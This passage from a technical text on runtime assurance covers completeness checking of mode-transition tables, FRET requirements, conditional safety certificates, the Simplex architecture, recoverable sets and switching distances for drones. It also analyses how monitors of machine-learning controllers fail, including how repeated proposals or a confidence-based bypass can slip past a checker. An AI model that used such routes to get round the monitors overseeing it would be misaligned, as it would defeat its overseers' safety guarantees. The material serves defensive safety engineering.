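*On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements* describes such analysis as determining whether large Boolean expressions are tautologies, that is, true for every combination of inputs. The robot's table is small enough for a program to try every combination. The two thresholds divide fresh bounds into three ranges, so with "missing" and "stale" the bound has five possible values. There are two possibilities for each of the other inputs, which gives 2 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 40 combinations in each of three modes, or 120 cases. For each case, the checker

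1. finds the rows for the current mode whose guards are true
2. keeps only those with the highest priority
3. reports a gap if no row is left, or a conflict if the remaining rows have different results.

In this draft, 108 cases pass and two have no row. In both of those, the robot is in model mode, the sensor and monitor work, and the bound is stale. They differ only in whether the reset button is pressed. Typical program code does nothing when no condition matches, so the robot would keep using the network after the evidence for it had expired.

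The other ten cases are conflicts between rows 10 and 11, which occur when the operator presses reset while the sensor is still broken. If the code happens to test row 11 first, the robot starts to move in a mode that depends entirely on that sensor.

If row 3 is changed to "bound is missing or stale" and row 11 to "operator presses reset and sensor works", each of the 120 cases has exactly one result. However, with the new row 3, the bound may expire on a quiet shift for lack of dangerous encounters, and the robot will then slow down although nothing is wrong with the network.

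A designer could have avoided both error reports by applying only the first matching row and adding a last row, "otherwise stay", because any table written that way passes both checks. But the gap would remain, and the system would stay in model mode with stale evidence. If a table needs a default, it should lead to a mode with less autonomy.

Larger tables are harder to check. Menghi, Balai and colleagues (2024), in *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, use a three-row table for a car as an illustration:

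- If the throttle is positive, the new speed is the previous speed plus the throttle value.
- If the previous speed was 160 km/h, the new speed is below 160.
- If the throttle is negative, the speed falls.

No row applies when the throttle is zero, unless the car was already at 160. When the throttle is positive and the speed is exactly 160, neither of the first two rows applies, because the first requires a speed above 160 and the second a speed below it.

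This table refers to earlier values, so a checker has to examine sequences of steps rather than single cases. Menghi's group proves that no algorithm can decide completeness and consistency for every table of this kind. Their tool determined whether each of the 160 tables in a benchmark was complete. It found conflicts where they existed, but could not confirm within two hours that a table had none. Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by having the monitor do the arithmetic on past data and give the rule only the result, as the robot does, although the monitor then needs its own verification.

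A checker also has to handle numeric ranges. If it treated "above 19%" and "at most 19%" as independent conditions, it would report a conflict between rows 4 and 5 that can never happen, because no value meets both.

People are not very good at these checks. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996, *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*) ran a checker on the specification of a medium-sized US Navy avionics program and found missing cases and conflicts, even though two independent teams had already reviewed it systematically. The paper also quotes a complaint from the certification of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada that reviewers spent so much effort on simple checks like these that they were distracted from harder safety questions.

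### What each notation can express

The Navy specification used a tabular notation called SCR (Software Cost Reduction), which dates from the late 1970s. Other notations are less simple so that they can describe time, physical motion or long sequences of events.

| Notation | What it expresses well | What tools can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR tables | Modes and the events that change them | Missing cases, conflicts, circular definitions | Long sequences of events are hard to see |
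| Statecharts | Modes inside other modes, controllers running in parallel | Determinism, deadlock, order of events | Interactions between parallel parts are hard to review by eye |
| Timed automata | Deadlines and timeouts | Whether the system can miss a deadline | Clocks are the only continuous quantities |
| Hybrid automata | Physical motion in each mode, such as braking | Whether the system can reach an unsafe state | No algorithm can decide this in general |
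| Temporal logic | Requirements on a whole run of the system | Whether a state machine meets them | Hard to read, and does not itself define the modes |
| Structured English (FRET) | Single requirements in readable form | Conflicts, after translation into logic | Awkward for changes of mode |

An SCR table lists only the events that change the mode, and any other event leaves the mode unchanged. Heitmeyer's group illustrates this with a reactor's cooling system, which has one mode each for water pressure that is too low, permitted or high. The convention keeps tables short, but a reader can't tell whether a missing demotion was forgotten or left out on purpose. The robot's table therefore also lists events that leave the mode unchanged.

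Statecharts allow modes to contain other modes. The robot's model mode and clear-only mode could both sit inside a larger state called "Moving", with a single transition to Stopped when the sensor fails. Any mode later added inside Moving would then have the same transition. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues used a related graphical language, RoboChart, in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Its safety controller has three modes. Above one radiation threshold the robot slows down, and above a higher one it halts and waits for people to retrieve it. In both of these modes the controller ignores movement commands from the operator. These guards test radiation rather than a model's reliability, but the structure is the same. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a state machine,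 searched 209 states and confirmed that the controller is deterministic and cannot get stuck.

Timed automata add clocks that run while the system is in a state, and guards can compare them with fixed limits. The robot's table treats "monitor is silent" as a ready-made input, whereas a timed automaton would also model the clock that measures the silence. A hybrid automaton also includes equations for how the robot's speed and position change in each mode. Designers need these equations to prove that the robot stops before it reaches an obstacle.

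### One requirement in English and in logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** means "at every moment from now on", and **F** means "at some moment from now on". A bound limits the time range, so **F**[0,2] means "at some moment within the next two time steps".

Few engineers are comfortable writing such formulas. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write requirements in restricted English and translates the result into formulas. A FRET sentence has up to five fields: the modes in which the requirement applies, the condition, the component, the timing and the response (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, 2025). Only the component and the response are compulsory.

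Take the requirement that the robot should "promptly" leave model mode when the bound is too high. Suppose the designers decide that "promptly" means within two seconds. In FRET's style, it becomes:

> Upon (model_mode & bound_above_19) Controller shall within 2 seconds satisfy !model_mode

The exclamation mark means "not". In temporal logic, the requirement is

**G**((model_mode ∧ bound_above_19) → **F**[0,2] ¬model_mode)

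or, in words: at every moment, if the robot is in model mode with a bound above 19%, then it is out of model mode at some moment within the next two steps. The formula counts steps, so it means two seconds only if the controller takes one step per second. At ten steps per second, the 2 would have to be 20.

The robot's table meets this requirement. Whenever a fresh bound is above 19% in model mode, row 1, 2 or 4 takes priority, and all three lead out of model mode at the next step. But the draft also met the requirement, despite its two mistakes. The formula covers only bounds that are too high, so checking it could not show that the draft did not provide for a stale bound. Checking individual requirements therefore does not replace the completeness check.

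FRET can also help produce the monitor. According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), FRET generates a version of each requirement that refers only to the past and passes it to a tool called Ogma. A running monitor needs this version because it cannot wait until the run ends to check whether something required "at some moment" has happened.

Much of the benefit comes before anyone runs a checker. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), engineers at an industrial partner said that FRET was useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement. The partner's 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller grew to 42 in FRET. Farrell and colleagues note that the requirements mentioned a nominal mode and a mode for preventing engine surge or stall, but gave no further detail about when to switch between them.

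Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, translated 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to dress, which took about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. Removing duplicates left 117 requirements. They then checked whether any system could satisfy them all. One requirement made the robot confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Two others made it use several means of communication before confirming a command if speech was incomplete or background noise was too loud. A command could meet both conditions, so the requirements conflicted. In four of the six categories, the check also found problems at the first moment of operation, because nobody had fully specified how the robot starts. Some checks ran out of time.

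FRET has two weaknesses that affect adaptation rules. First, its natural way to refer to a mode, "in model_mode", restricts when a requirement applies but cannot describe a move to another mode. The robot's requirement therefore treats the mode as an ordinary variable, which is one of the workarounds Farrell's group suggests. Second, FRET accepts phrases like "with probability at least 0.9", but its conflict check ignores the probability, so two incompatible requirements for a model's reliability could pass the check.

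### Conditional safety certificates

A team can write a table like the robot's only if it knows every component. But the predictor, the position tracker and the robot might come from three suppliers, and customers might combine them in ways nobody has analysed. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are a proposal for such cases. *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) explains them using a tractor and a baler, a machine that collects straw and controls the tractor's speed and steering while it works.

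A ConSert lists several *guarantees* for a component, ordered from best to worst. Each guarantee has a condition made up of *demands* and *runtime evidence*. Demands are guarantees that other components must provide, and runtime evidence is any check during operation that returns true or false. Experts examine the safety argument for every guarantee before the component enters service. Once the machines are connected, software evaluates the conditions, starting with components that depend on no others.

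The baler has three levels. The highest permits full automation. The middle one permits it only in certain areas, because bystanders are more common near houses and an unexpected start is riskier there. The baler could locate itself using satellite positioning and a map, though Schneider's group points out that this mechanism would also need to be safe. The lowest level needs no evidence and allows very little. It rules out automatic steering and acceleration from a standstill, for example.

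A ConSert for the warehouse robot could look like this:

| Component | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Misses at most 19% of coming collisions | Tracker guarantees positions to within 10 cm, and a fresh bound is at most 19% |
| Robot, level 1 | May drive past other robots | Predictor gives its guarantee, and proximity sensor works |
| Robot, level 2 | May drive when nothing is near | Proximity sensor works |
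| Robot, level 3 | Stands still | None |

If a customer installs a cheaper tracker that guarantees positions only to within 30 cm, the predictor's guarantee no longer holds and the robot starts at level 2, without anyone having to test that combination in advance.

A ConSert is deterministic because the robot uses the best level whose condition is true, and complete because the last level has no condition. But its conditions do not include the current mode, so it cannot by itself apply a stricter limit for returning to model mode than for staying in it. It also does not describe how to move safely between levels. It therefore works better as a source of guards for the transition table than as a replacement for it. Its evidence is either true or false, so someone has to convert an uncertain measurement into a yes or no first. Schneider and colleagues leave uncertainty in the evaluation to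 future work.

### Do a few modes waste information?

A rule with three modes treats a bound of 3% the same as one of 18.9%, but changes mode when 18.9% becomes 19.1%. A continuous rule could reduce autonomy gradually. The drones in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (2021) estimate the reliability of their vision model from several continuous measurements of the operating conditions, and most of that detail is lost if the estimate only selects one of three modes. Requirements can also be graded. Cheng and colleagues describe RELAX and FLAGS, two methods for writing requirements that use fuzzy logic so that a system can meet a goal to some degree.

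The simplified robot shows how much a coarse rule can cost. Suppose that the network misses 25% of coming collisions and still clears 87.34% of safe moves. The three-mode rule puts the robot in clear-only mode, with no collisions but five attempts per move. A graded rule could instead consult the network in a share *q* of encounters and wait in the rest, so that

collisions per move = 0.2*mq* / (0.2 + *q*(0.6*c* + 0.2*m*))

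With *q* = 0.47 this is 5%, exactly the operator's limit, and the robot needs 2.1 attempts per move. It would be more than twice as fast as in clear-only mode.

But the graded rule uses up the whole safety margin and depends on an accurate estimate of the miss rate. If the true miss rate were 35% instead of 25%, the same *q* would lead to collisions on 6.9% of moves. The robot would have no collisions in clear-only mode, however wrong the estimate was.

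The main argument for modes is that people can review and test them. A reviewer can read 12 rows, and a program can check all 120 cases. The argument is weaker when the alternative is a very simple continuous rule, since it is easy to verify that a speed never rises when the bound rises. It is much stronger when several continuous inputs interact, because no finite list then covers everything the controller might do.

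Designers can also recover much of the lost performance by adding a mode. If the robot had a fourth mode in which it consulted the network in half of all encounters, it could use that mode up to a miss rate of about 24% and would need roughly two attempts per move. The extra mode and threshold would increase the number of cases from 120 to 192, which a program can still check instantly. Designers could instead have each mode set a maximum speed and let the robot vary its speed continuously below it. Reviewers would then need to show only that the maximum is safe. For most machines, either option seems better than a fully continuous rule.

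### Thresholds and names

Neither check can show that a threshold is right. If someone typed 91% instead of 19% throughout the robot's table, all 120 cases would still pass. The 19% depends on the operator's limit of 5% and on an assumption about traffic, neither of which appears in the table. The dressing robot's numbers came from an expert's experience in the laboratory. "Timely" became five time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. These values may be sensible, but translating them into logic did not test them.

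The checks also assume that each input represents what it is meant to represent. SCR distinguishes a quantity in the world, such as the water pressure in a reactor, from the reading that the software receives. For the warehouse robot, the quantity is the true miss rate, and the reading is a bound calculated from past cases. A proof about the table applies to the true rate only if those cases were independent and completely labelled, and the network has not changed since.

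Even in careful work, the description of a formula may not match what it requires. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a formula for the nuclear robot as saying that warning-level radiation "always triggers entry into Caution mode". But the formula requires that, with probability 1, radiation is at the warning level and the robot is in caution mode at some same moment. A controller that ignored ten warnings and reacted to the eleventh could satisfy it. A controller that reacted to every warning would fail if there was any chance of a mission without warnings.

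The robot's bound must be recorded with its definition, which is the 95% upper bound on the share of *coming collisions* that the network missed, valid for one hour. If a software update changed "coming collisions" to "all cases", the network that always answers "safe" would have a miss rate of only 8.4% on Fan and Lin's first dataset. Its upper bound would be below 10%, so it would be given control of the robot under row 9.

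## Handing over to a fallback in time

A complete transition table with well-chosen thresholds can still demote a model too late. The warehouse robot's CUSUM reacts only after at least four collisions, because it counts failures that have already happened. A moving machine also needs time and space to change course. If the fallback takes over when the robot is moving at full speed one metre from a wall, the robot will hit the wall, even if engineers verified the fallback carefully. Designers therefore have to work out in which situations the fallback can still keep the machine safe, and make the controller switch while the machine is in one of them.

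### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance follows the *Simplex architecture*, which Seto, Sha and colleagues described in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while a system keeps running. It combines an unverified controller, which performs well but might issue any command, with a verified fallback controller, a monitor and a switch that selects between the two controllers.

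The switch is an autonomy controller with two modes. Its guard tests the machine's physical state, such as its position and speed, rather than the model's reliability. If a drone has to stay inside a circle, for example, the guard can test its distance from the edge. The guard works the same way whether the model's commands are excellent or random, so nobody needs to know how often the model is right.

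A design that hands over to a fallback is attractive for machine learning because engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not the model. NASA and ASTM, a standards organisation, have both published guidance on it.

### Recoverable states

A rule that simulates the next few seconds with the model in control, and switches to the fallback if the simulation reaches an unsafe state, can switch too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A machine starts in state A. The fallback would keep it there, but the model moves it to state B. B is not itself unsafe, so a rule that looks one step ahead permits the move. But from B, both the model and the fallback lead to a crash. Looking further ahead does not solve the problem in general, because a longer series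 of harmless-looking states could lie between B and the crash.

What matters is whether the machine stays in a *recoverable set*. A set of states *R* is recoverable if

- *R* contains no unsafe state
- from every state in *R*, one step of the fallback leads to another state in *R*.

The fallback can then keep the machine in *R* for as long as necessary. If the machine starts in *R*, and the controller lets the model act only when the action would keep the machine in *R*, the machine never reaches an unsafe state. In the example, *R* contains only A, so the controller would block the move to B.

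This rule can be too cautious. If the model would always return from B to A by itself, leaving it in control would be safe, but the rule still blocks the move to B because the fallback cannot get out of B. The rule does not take into account the model's ability to return because nobody has verified the model.

### The switching distance for a drone

Suppose one drone follows another in a straight line and must stay more than 20 m behind it. The gap never closes faster than 10 m/s, which is the difference between the follower's highest speed and the leader's lowest. The fallback slows the follower at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks the gap every 0.5 seconds.

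In the worst case, the gap starts closing at full speed immediately after a check. The controller has to leave room for the following:

- Before the next check, the gap shrinks by 10 × 0.5 = 5 m.
- The fallback needs 10/2 = 5 seconds to remove the closing speed. The average closing speed during this time is 5 m/s, so the gap shrinks by another 25 m.
- The required 20 m must still be left at the end.

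With required gap *D*, highest closing speed *u*, check interval *τ* and braking rate *A*, this gives

switching gap = *D* + *uτ* + *u*²/(2*A*) = 20 + 5 + 25 = 50 m

So the model may stay in control only while the gap is above 50 m. Checking every 2 seconds would raise this switching gap to 65 m, and checking every 0.1 seconds would lower it to 46 m. Even continuous checking could not bring it below 45 m, because the follower still needs its braking distance. Other delays also increase the switching gap. For example, if the fallback took 0.3 seconds to start braking, the gap would grow by 3 m.

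### The NASA proof rule

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general rule. They proved the rule in PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Its ingredients are:

- *S*, the safety property (for the drones, a gap above 20 m)
- *M*, the condition under which the model may run (a gap above 50 m)
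- *G*, a condition under which the fallback can still keep the system safe
- α and β, the system under the control of the model and of the fallback
- m(α), short for m_{τ,M}(α), the system under the model with *M* checked at least every *τ* seconds
- Γ, what engineers know about the starting state

The symbol ⊢ means "implies" here, [*p*]*X* means that *X* holds after every possible run of *p*, and *p*\* means any number of repetitions of *p*. Engineers have to prove three things:

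1. **Γ ⊢ S ∧ (M ∨ G).** The system starts in a safe state, and either the model may run or the fallback can take over safely.
2. **S ⊢ [m(α)](S ∧ (M ∨ G)).** Whatever the model does between checks, the system is still safe afterwards, and if *M* no longer holds, the fallback can still take over safely.
3. **G ⊢ [β\*]S.** Once *G* holds, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The rule then gives

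Γ ⊢ [((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))\*] S

The part in square brackets describes the switching. The system runs the model with its monitor if *M* holds and the fallback if it doesn't, then repeats. The whole line means that the system remains safe however long this switching continues.

For the drones, *G* can require the gap to exceed 20 m plus the braking distance at the current speed. Suppose they start 80 m apart, so that *M* holds. The model can run only after a check finds a gap above 50 m, and the gap is still above 45 m at the next check. That gap is safe and leaves room to brake, which proves the second obligation. Braking uses at most 25 m of the 45 m, which proves the third. The argument assumes nothing about the model except limits on speed, so it covers even a model that always flies towards the leader.

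*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to three operations of drones, or unmanned aircraft systems (UAS), including following a leader. The switching condition printed in the paper's draft gives 44.75 m for the values above, and its switching gap shrinks, rather than grows, when checks become less frequent. A follower that obeyed it could come within 14.75 m of the leader. This may be only a misprint, but it is a good reason to recalculate a printed threshold before using it, even if a theorem prover checked the underlying proof.

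Another of the operations involves a drone flying directly towards the one under control. Braking would not help because the other drone would keep coming, so the fallback moves sideways. With a top speed *V* for each drone and a sideways acceleration *A*, Slagel and colleagues give the distance at which the manoeuvre must begin as

*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*))

The square root is the time needed to move *D* metres sideways. With *D* = 20 m, *V* = 10 m/s, *A* = 2 m/s² and a check every 0.5 seconds, the distance is about 119 m.

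In the remaining operation, a fixed-wing aircraft has to stay within a circular area. The model may fly it in an inner circle, and outside that circle the fallback turns it back towards the centre. The ring between the two boundaries must be at least as wide as the distance flown between two of the monitor's checks plus twice the largest turning radius. An aircraft that flies at up to 20 m/s and can turn within a radius of 50 m would need a ring 110 m wide if the monitor checked every 0.5 seconds.

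### The condition for switching back

In the basic rule, nothing specifies when the fallback must return control. To add this, Slagel and colleagues introduce a condition *N* under which the fallback remains in control, and have the monitor check it at least every *τ* seconds. Engineers must then prove the third obligation for this monitored fallback, and one more statement:

¬N ⊢ M

Whenever the fallback's time is over, the model must be allowed to run. If *N* and *M* could both be false at once, neither controller would be allowed to act, as in the case that the warehouse robot's draft table left uncovered. For the follower, *N* could be "the gap is at most 60 m". The fallback then stops only when the gap is above 60 m, which is more than the 50 m the model needs. In the head-on case, the fallback stops once the other drone is more than 20 m behind.

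A separate rule covers whether the system can return to a state that satisfies *M*. It proves only that some run does so, not that every run does. The side condition also concerns only the physical state. A follower 61 m behind its leader, for example, has room for another mistake, but the model that made the last one may be no better than before.

### When the guard relies on the failing sensor

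A state guard can prevent even the first accident and needs no labelled cases, but it does not make reliability estimates unnecessary. The proof for the drones is about the true gap, and the controller has only a measurement of that gap.

Suppose a neural network estimates the gap from camera images and, in fog, overestimates it by 20 m. When the true gap is just over 30 m, the controller receives an estimate of just over 50 m and lets the model continue. The gap then shrinks by 5 m before the next check and by another 25 m during braking, so the follower almost touches the leader. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the guard can't detect the danger because it relies on the wrong estimate.

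Designers can allow for a known error: if the measured gap is never more than 3 m too large, a switching gap of 53 m is enough. But this limit is itself a claim about reliability, and fog may make it false. A second guard can test the claim, for example by comparing the camera with a radar and demoting the model when large errors become too common. This reliability guard makes sure that the gap is measured well enough for the state guard to ensure there is room to brake. If the reliability guard triggers the switch, the fallback must not depend on the same camera.

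The choice of guard therefore depends on what the model does in the system. If the model only chooses actions, a state guard can contain it without any estimate of the model's reliability. If the model supplies the guard's measurements, the system needs either a reliability guard or an independent sensor. The warehouse robot's collision predictor determines whether a move is treated as safe, although it does not drive the robot. In the simplified robot, each move is also a single step, so a state guard could not stop it partway. A real robot with a long-range distance sensor could brake during the move, so it would depend much less on the predictor's miss rate.

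Occasional wrong readings are easier to handle than a lasting failure. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) uses four levels of risk for a car following another. At the lowest level, the monitor can get the distance wrong in two successive checks before the car violates its safe distance. At the next level it can be wrong once, and at the third not at all. For the drone, allowing for two wrong checks would add 10 m to the switching gap, bringing it to 60 m.

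Nigam and Talcott's method automatically generates proofs that the monitor checks often enough not to miss a dangerous state between checks, and that the fallback returns the system to the lowest level of risk within a time limit without passing through the highest. Their first definition of the levels for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing made recovery hard to prove, because the levels become almost identical as the speed approaches zero. They therefore extended the lowest level to include any car that is very slow or very far from the crossing.

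### A taxiing aircraft with several monitors

A demonstration by Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-systems company, combined physical guards with a check on the model's inputs. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a taxiway or runway from camera images. Its estimates guide the steering. Three monitors estimate the sideways distance from the centre line by conventional methods:

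- The GPS monitor adds up measured velocities over time, and is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor looks for the painted line, and takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good position, and is the last resort.

Another program then selects normal operation, slowing down or halting. Slowing down reduces the damage from an accident and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also shortens the stopping distance, which makes more positions recoverable. For the drones, halving the highest closing speed to 5 m/s would cut the switching gap from 50 m to under 29 m. For the aircraft, slowing down also avoids some unnecessary stops on a runway.

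A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. In Cofer's design, a physical guard reduces the network's authority, and this monitor helps restore it after a temporary slowdown or halt.

The team tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One network trained only on morning images had to steer at 4 p.m., and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports no failure rates, so the tests show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would fail. Other researchers have calculated such probabilities for taxiing systems. The computer-vision monitor also depends on camera images, so glare could affect it as well as the network, and GPS is then the better check. Cofer also points to a more basic problem, that engineers may not always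 find a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network.

### Switching later without losing safety

A guard set for the worst case switches too early most of the time. The follower's 50 m guard is set for a gap closing at 10 m/s, so it switches at that distance even when the follower is flying much more slowly. A *barrier certificate* can take the current speed into account. It is a function of the state that is positive while the fallback can still keep the system safe and cannot become negative while the fallback is in control.

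For the follower, let *v* be the amount by which its speed exceeds the leader's lowest speed. One barrier certificate is

*b* = gap − 20 − *v*²/4

where *v*²/4 is the braking distance. While the follower brakes, the gap shrinks by at most *v* metres per second, and the braking distance shrinks by exactly *v* metres per second, so *b* never falls. The controller only has to switch before *b* could become negative by the next check. At full speed this again requires 50 m. But if *v* is 4 m/s and can rise by at most 2 m/s², then 28.5 m is enough.

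Such a condition is hard to find by hand for a complicated system. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* describes a method that derives it automatically from the certificate. The method uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function's future value from its present value and rates of change. The researchers tested it on simulated microgrids (small local power networks) controlled by neural networks. When a controller behaved unsafely, the system switched to the fallback, on average, only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. The system also remained safe when the neural network was deliberately attacked and only approximate equations for the microgrid were available. The safety guarantee in that case requires a bound on the error of those equations and is no more reliable than that bound.

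Miller and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their switching rule earns one point for each time step in which the unverified controller is in charge. An unsafe state brings a penalty large enough to outweigh all earlier reward. Later points count for less, so with their settings the total reward can never exceed 200 points. In a run of 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485 points, which still counts for about 200 if it comes at the end.

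They compared the learned rule with one that calculates all the states the system could reach and switches if any of them is forbidden. The table shows the average share of time each rule left the unverified controller in charge, over 100 randomised runs per scenario.

| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Turning vehicle following a leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
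| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among buildings and other obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned rule used the unverified controller more in three scenarios and less in two. Neither rule caused a safety violation in these runs. In a separate test with three starting positions for the cars, a rule based on simple simulations led to safety violations from two positions, and the reachability rule from one. The learned rule was also faster, taking about 6 milliseconds per decision with four aircraft instead of 876. A slower decision means that the machine travels farther before it switches.

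Miller's group prove only that a learned rule with the highest possible reward is safe if any safe rule exists, and training may not find that rule. The reachability rule did better in some scenarios, which suggests that training did not always find the highest-reward rule. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%. The switch is also now a neural network, although Simplex was designed to keep unverified software out of that position.

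### When the model can try again

So far the model has made one proposal at a time, but many planning programs generate several actions or try another after a rejection. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with proofs but no experiments, examines how this affects the error rate of the component that checks the actions.

Suppose the checker wrongly approves an unsafe action with probability *α*, and all the actions that the model proposes are unsafe. If the model can make *k* proposals, the probability that at least one of them gets through is

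1 − (1 − *α*)^*k*

For *α* = 5%, this is 0.40 for ten proposals and 0.92 for 50. Retrying alone can get a proposal past the checker, even if the model isn't trying to deceive it.

The formula assumes that the checker's errors are independent. If glare makes the checker approve all the proposals or none, retrying adds no risk. If its errors never coincide, the probability is *kα*, or 0.50 for ten proposals. This is the worst case, so designers who don't know how the errors are related have to plan for it.

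Wan's group show that the checker should certify a whole set of actions and limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe action, meaning one that might leave the fallback unable to keep the system safe. The worst possible model will choose an unsafe action if the set contains one, but no model can choose one from a set that has none, however many attempts it makes. The probability that the worst possible model executes an unsafe action is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains one.

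For example, suppose the follower is flying 8 m/s faster than the leader's lowest speed, and the monitor can establish only that the gap is between 42 and 48 m. The checker must certify accelerations that are safe for every gap in that range, so the shortest gap, 42 m, sets the limit. By the same arithmetic as before, the follower may accelerate at no more than about 0.9 m/s² until the next check. If a better sensor narrowed the range to between 45 and 48 m, even 2 m/s² would be safe. Worse measurements therefore restrict the model more, but they don't make the system less safe.

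Over a whole run, the probability of a safety violation is at most

Γ + Σε_t + η

Here Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the estimated range (not the starting conditions of the NASA rule), ε_t is the probability that the checker certifies the wrong set for that range at step *t*, and η is the remaining risk in the engineers' advance proof about the fallback. If the checker's calculation is deterministic and engineers have shown that it is correct, every ε_t is zero. For the estimated range, designers can use a confidence sequence, which can limit the chance of error to 0.1% over the whole run. A separate allowance of 0.1% at each step would add up to 100% over 1,000 steps.

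The bound remains the same if someone retrains or replaces the model, even in the middle of a run. A worse model will cause more handovers to the fallback, but it cannot increase the bound. This independence rests on several assumptions:

- *There is no bypass.* The machine carries out a proposal only if it is in the certified set, and otherwise uses the fallback. The model must also have no way to enlarge the set. A rule that skipped the check whenever the model reported high confidence would break this assumption, whereas using low confidence to remove actions from the set would not.
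- *The fallback works.* Engineers have to show in advance that the system stays safe if it carries out only safe proposals or switches to the fallback, whichever model makes the proposals.
- *The estimated range covers the whole state.* If 13 measurements each have their own 95% interval and their errors are independent, all 13 intervals are right only 51% of the time.
- *The estimate holds for any model.* A range based on the typical behaviour of one model may be wrong if its replacement takes the machine into different situations.
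- *A single checker controls all actions.* With several checkers on separate channels, the proof would need new calculations.

A further technical assumption, about the mathematical behavior of the sets, always holds when the model chooses from a finite list of actions. The classic Simplex design is a special case with one proposal per step and exact knowledge of the state, in which only η remains. Wan's group do not explain how to calculate which actions are safe in a given state, and this may be the hardest part for a complicated machine.

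Engineers can freely replace the model that proposes actions. But if a neural network also estimates the state, the risk of its errors is part of Γ, and engineers have to examine that risk again after retraining the network.

### When two states look alike

Fog can make the estimated range so wide that no useful action is safe throughout it. Wan and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what any checker can do in such a case. Suppose the follower is closing at 10 m/s, and the gap is either 60 m or 46 m. At 60 m it may continue at full speed until the next check, but at 46 m it has to brake now. The camera images are nearly the same in both cases. Then

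*ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

where

- *ᾱ* is the highest permitted probability that the checker certifies an unsafe action when the gap is 46 m
- *β* is the highest permitted probability that it refuses to let the follower continue when the gap is 60 m
- *δ* measures how different the observations are in the two states, from 0 if they have identical probabilities to 1 if nobody could confuse them.

The proof starts at 46 m, where the checker may let the follower continue with probability at most *ᾱ*. The probability of any decision based on the observations can differ by at most *δ* between the two states, so at 60 m the checker lets the follower continue with probability at most *ᾱ* + *δ*. To be useful, the checker has to let the follower continue there with probability at least 1 − *β*.

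If *δ* is 0.1 and the operator accepts an unsafe approval in at most 1% of cases, *β* must be at least 0.89, so the checker will stop the follower in at least 89% of the cases where it could safely have continued. A better algorithm cannot avoid this, because the proof holds for any checker and any kind of sensor noise. The limit applies to a single decision with a fixed way of collecting observations. A radar that worked in fog could relax the limit by increasing *δ*. More data will not help if no available observation distinguishes the two states at all.

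Despite this result, the follower can still be safe in fog. Designers might be able to rule out a 46 m gap in advance, for instance by keeping the drones further apart whenever fog is forecast. Otherwise, the follower can take an action that is safe in both states. The controller can brake without knowing the true gap, because braking is safe at 46 m and merely slow at 60 m.

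## Restoring autonomy and preventing rapid switching

Braking keeps the drone safe in fog, but when the fog clears, the controller has to decide whether to let the model fly again. Promoting a model is a different problem from demoting it, partly because mistakes have different consequences. If the warehouse robot's controller wrongly demotes a good network, the robot needs five attempts per move instead of 1.4. If the controller wrongly promotes a network that misses 92.31% of upcoming collisions, about a fifth of the robot's moves end in a collision.

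A demoted model may also stop producing evidence about its reliability, which a model in control keeps producing, if only by failing. Without new evidence, the robot's bound goes stale after an hour, and row 8 of the transition table then keeps the robot in clear-only mode permanently.

### Running the model silently

The usual remedy is to let the model continue to make predictions that have no effect. In clear-only mode this works as follows:

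1. Another robot comes near, and the network predicts whether a move would cause a collision.
2. The robot waits, whatever the prediction.
3. The robot tracks the other machine and calculates whether a move would have ended in a collision.
4. The monitor compares the result with the prediction and updates the miss rate.

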